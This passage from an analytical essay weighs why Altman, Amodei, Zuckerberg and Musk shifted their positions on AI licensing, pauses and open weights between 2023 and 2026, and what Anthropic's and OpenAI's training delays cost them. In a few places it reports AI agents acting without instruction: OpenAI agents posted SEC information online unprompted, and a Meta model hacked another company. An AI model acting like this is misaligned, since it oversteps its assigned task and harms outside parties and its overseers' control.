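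| Explanation | When a position should change | In which direction |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence about AI | Soon after an incident or a jump in ability | Towards more caution if the evidence is alarming, even when caution is expensive |
| Commercial position | When a company gains or loses a lead, or changes what it sells | Towards whatever helps the company |
| The administration in power | After an election or a change of officials | Towards what the White House wants |
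| Pressure from employees or the public | After resignations, open letters or bad polls | Towards what the critics demand |

Commercial interest could explain support for a slowdown from either a leading company or a trailing one, because a slowdown can help the leader stay ahead or help the other catch up. The explanation is useful only if it fits what the company was selling and which competitors it was trying to catch at the time.

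### Altman's licensing agency

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Altman warned that if AI went badly it would be "lights-out for all of us" (Bove 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*). In February he wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that the most advanced developers might eventually have to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. On 16 May he told a Senate subcommittee that he would "form a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and let it revoke licences. Six days later, he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in *Governance of Superintelligence* that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth in frontier capability.

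Altman's message that month also depended on his audience. On 24 May, he said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the remark two days later. He could support licences for future models and still dislike rules that would burden ChatGPT without contradicting himself, but the licence was only an idea, while the AI Act was a bill that would impose duties on his company.

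On 8 May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. This was nearly the opposite of his 2023 proposal. He may not have changed his mind about the danger, since someone can think AI is very dangerous and still think an approval agency would make things worse.

Trump's return to office plausibly explains part of this reversal, but not all of it. He revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and the day after the inauguration Altman joined him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. But OpenAI had already opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, while Biden was president.

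OpenAI's commercial position seems to explain its gradual retreat from supporting licensing better than new evidence about danger does. In May 2023 OpenAI was well ahead, and a licensing requirement would have hindered its competitors more. Two years later it had several close rivals and an enormous need for capital, and it could lose customers if a release was delayed. New evidence about danger is a weaker explanation because models had become more capable, which should have made requiring approval look more attractive. However, DeepSeek's January 2025 model suggested that Chinese developers were closer to American ones than many Americans had thought, which made any delay look riskier.

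For much of 2026, Altman talked mainly about who would control AI. In February he called democratisation the safest path (Business Today, 2026), and in April *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) presented a choice between power held by a few and power spread widely. In late August he told a podcaster that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). Three weeks later he backed pacing. On 30 November he asked for limits on superintelligence because "we must ensure that people remain in control of the future" (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026).

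The August and November sentences are nearly identical but support different policies. In August the threat to people's control was a handful of companies, and in November it was the intelligence of the AI itself. The November proposal looks more like a return to an old idea, in a weaker form, than a change of mind. The two essays from 2023 had already suggested shared limits on growth. His 2023 plan was stricter in one respect, because an agency could have revoked a developer's licence, while the 2026 limits have no enforcer yet.

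### Amodei and the promise to pause

Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He recommended requiring new models to pass a "rigorous battery of safety tests" before release, including tests by outsiders and government experts.

This fits poorly with his argument in June 2026 that disclosure laws were the right choice in 2023 and 2024. He did warn the senators that the science of testing was at an early stage, so he may have wanted the tests in principle and later concluded that nobody could run them properly. Even so, his summary simplifies the record. He asked for compulsory tests in 2023, his company asked for a softer SB 1047 in 2024, and he asked for a federal transparency standard in 2025 before returning to compulsory tests in 2026.

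Amodei also changed his tone for the Trump administration. In October 2025, after David Sacks accused Anthropic of scaring people to capture regulators, Amodei published a statement that stressed how much the company and the administration agreed on. But deference to the White House explains little of what he did, since he publicly fought the proposed ban on state AI laws in June 2025 and refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026.

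Anthropic's promises about its own conduct changed more than its chief executive's speeches. In September 2023, the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels and committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In March 2025, at CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said a model would reach the third level if its instructions enabled an unskilled person to do what would otherwise take, for example, a PhD in virology. He said this might raise the number of people capable of a biological attack from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions. He added, "fingers crossed, I think our commitments have held up pretty well."

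Anthropic had already loosened the policy once by then. The October 2024 version allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's central promise. Under the third version, it would consider a delay only if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of determining how dangerous a model was.

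The argument about rivals is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it just as easily in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026, a pause would have interrupted a large, fast-growing business rather than what had been mainly a research company. In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to $10 billion in 2025.

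New evidence about AI doesn't explain the February change well. In the same interview, Amodei said that the technology's progress "has gone about as I expected it to go", give or take a year or two. If the models were becoming dangerous about when he expected, the promise to pause was more relevant than before.

### Why the calls for a slowdown came in September 2026

Seven months later, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. Both of his reasons, the faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face, came after the interview with Patel. He says he dismissed a pause in 2023 because researchers couldn't have used the time well, so he could change his proposal without changing his basic view of the danger, though he did change his estimate of how soon the worst dangers might arrive.

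On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same day that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

The timing is equally consistent with employee pressure. Staff at the main companies had published their open letter in July. On 8 September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, said he was leaving and wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed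 a joint slowdown with his staff that week. Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon's announcement. It was 3,800 words long and included a three-step plan, so he had probably begun it before the announcement, but he may well have heard the same complaints inside the company for months.

These two explanations are hard to separate, because the employees were reacting to the same incidents as their bosses. Meta offers a partial test, because one of its models had also hacked another company days before Zuckerberg published his essay in August, and he still argued for wider release. So an alarming incident isn't enough by itself to make a chief executive more cautious. What the company sells and what its leader already believed also seem to matter, and Amodei and Altman had both been warning about loss of control for years.

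Companies can't have made the September statements to please the White House, because the administration opposed a pause. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Sacks suggested that the executives had the next Congress in mind instead, and called their statements a possible "election-season psyop". Berkowitz noted that the midterms were 51 days away and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal, which gave companies a reason to propose something milder first. Amodei and Altman published more detailed proposals on 30 November, after the election. This suggests that the statements were more than an election stunt, but it doesn't rule out a political motive, because the Democrats had won and were about to take control of Congress, and companies acting only out of political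 interest would have kept going too.

### Zuckerberg's turns on open weights

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which argued that open models would be safer than closed ones and good for Meta. He wrote that selling access to AI models "isn't our business model", so Meta lost little by giving Llama away. But in an interview that April, he had said that Meta would stop releasing its models openly if their abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible.

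A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta had formed a new research division a month earlier, and over the following year it prioritized models it could keep proprietary and charge for, as Griffin and Wagner reported. In August 2026, Zuckerberg mentioned open source at least 16 times in *The Future is for Everyone*. The same day, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer and said it intended to release the weights of a version of the more powerful Muse Spark.

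Meta became more guarded about releasing model weights in 2025 and less guarded in 2026, while models became steadily more capable. If new evidence of danger had driven these changes, Meta should have kept becoming more guarded. Zuckerberg's stated safety concern in 2025 may have been real, and Meta could have found safer ways to release weights since then, but he has not adequately explained why the concern eased as the technology became more capable.

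Politics is also a poor explanation for Zuckerberg's first change of position, which moved him away from the White House's view. A week before *Personal Superintelligence* appeared, the Trump administration had published an AI action plan that encouraged open-weight models.

Meta's commercial position is consistent with both of his shifts. Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, and Meta then spent heavily on new researchers, which gave it a reason to want revenue from their work. By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the clear leaders. A company that trails them can release open weights to win over developers and push down its rivals' prices. Meta still earns its money from advertising, so it can afford to give models away more easily than they can.

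Zuckerberg's belief about concentrated power has hardly changed. He argued against a closed future in 2024 and again in 2026. Meta's releases have changed much more, so the essay is a poor guide to which weights the company will publish next. The promised version of Muse Spark will be better evidence, especially if it is close to Meta's best model.

### Musk's pause letter and his own company

Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. He had registered an AI company, X.AI, about two weeks before the letter came out, and he announced it in July, within those six months. He said at the launch that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic.

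Musk technically didn't break the terms of the pause letter he had signed. It covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI's first model, released in November 2023, was weaker. That limit also suited him, because a pause would have held OpenAI in place while a newcomer caught up.

Musk's fear of AI seems sincere. He was calling AI an existential threat in 2014, before he helped found OpenAI or a competitor to it. In 2024 he backed SB 1047, which a businessman purely hostile to regulation would have opposed. His belief that AI is dangerous looks stable, but his remedy has shifted between asking everyone to stop and building a rival of his own.

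Musk's support for Amodei in September 2026 surprised people in the industry. Berkowitz wrote that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That is true of the calls that summer, but he did sign the 2023 letter. Every explanation for his support except deference to Trump more or less fits. His company was again behind the leaders, so it had something to gain from a slowdown, and the Hugging Face attack was the kind of event he had been predicting. His comment that "Dario is right" and his signature on a voluntary accord are too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

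### What the delays cost

A company's expensive actions are better evidence of how much it values safety than its essays are. But a delay shows that a company values safety only if it costs more in lost business than it gains in reputation, including goodwill from customers, recruits and lawmakers. If a delay costs $2 billion and earns $3 billion in goodwill, a company that doesn't care about safety would also delay. If it earns only $1 billion, the company must have valued the extra safety at more than $1 billion.

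Anthropic's first delay does well on this test. At the CFR event, Amodei said the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it wasn't sure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. Hardly anyone outside the industry was watching, so Anthropic had little reputation to gain. It may have lost a great deal by waiting, since OpenAI became a household name in the meantime. But nobody knew that ChatGPT would be such a success, and a loss that a company didn't foresee shows less about what it was willing to give up. The account of Anthropic's motives also comes from Amodei himself.

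OpenAI halted training twice in the second half of 2026. The first halt followed the Hugging Face attack, and Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources to safety. The second came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In one case, the agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

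OpenAI confirmed the September halt and later called the harm to its competitive position "real", according to Constantin. Outsiders can't estimate that harm without knowing how long the halt lasted and how many chips stood idle. It was smaller than it sounds, partly because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched on 3 September, between the two halts. Demand for Astra was so high that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, Siddiqui reported. A company that short of computing power loses less by pausing a training run, at least if it can use some of the same chips to serve customers.

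OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to stop. Its agents had just bothered several government agencies, and another incident during the investigation would have been hard to defend in court or in Congress. But the halt won it no favour with Trump, who said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Earlier in the month, Altman had postponed OpenAI's public offering, citing safety work. The delay may have been expensive, although private companies also disclose less about their incidents.

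Anthropic's delay is better documented, but the account comes from a single source. In his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company first wanted better alignment and better security for its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment projects. Amodei might extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*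 (Eadicicco, 2026) added that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If all progress stopped for six weeks, a company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. But Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, which is about 3% of a three-month lead. If that estimate is right, the delay barely hurts Anthropic's competitive position, but it also makes the world only a little safer. The transfer of staff may matter more, because it redirects research that would otherwise have continued.

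Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company had gone public only 11 days earlier, in a record offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If it was worth $1 trillion, each 1% rise added $10 billion to its value, so *R* may easily have been greater than *C*. But Amodei couldn't have been sure the shares would rise when he made the decision, because new shareholders might just as well have sold when they heard that the next product would be late.

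Forum commenters questioned the pause under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). One wondered whether Anthropic had already finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a trick. A third pointed out that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time that autumn, so Anthropic could slow down without falling behind its main rival. The embedded evaluators could settle the first question if they can see whether a training run was ready to start in November.

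The delay resembles what Anthropic promised in 2023 and stopped promising in February 2026. Amodei wrote that the company waited because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had. Unlike under the 2023 promise, Anthropic waited by choice and could decide differently next time. Amodei also claimed that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz finds the record mixed, with some costly decisions that were right, some failures, and some cases in which the company had little choice.

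A company that cared only about profit might also delay its next model to improve security first, even if the delay was expensive. Anthropic's weights are probably its most valuable property, and a thief who copied the next model could offer the same product for almost nothing.
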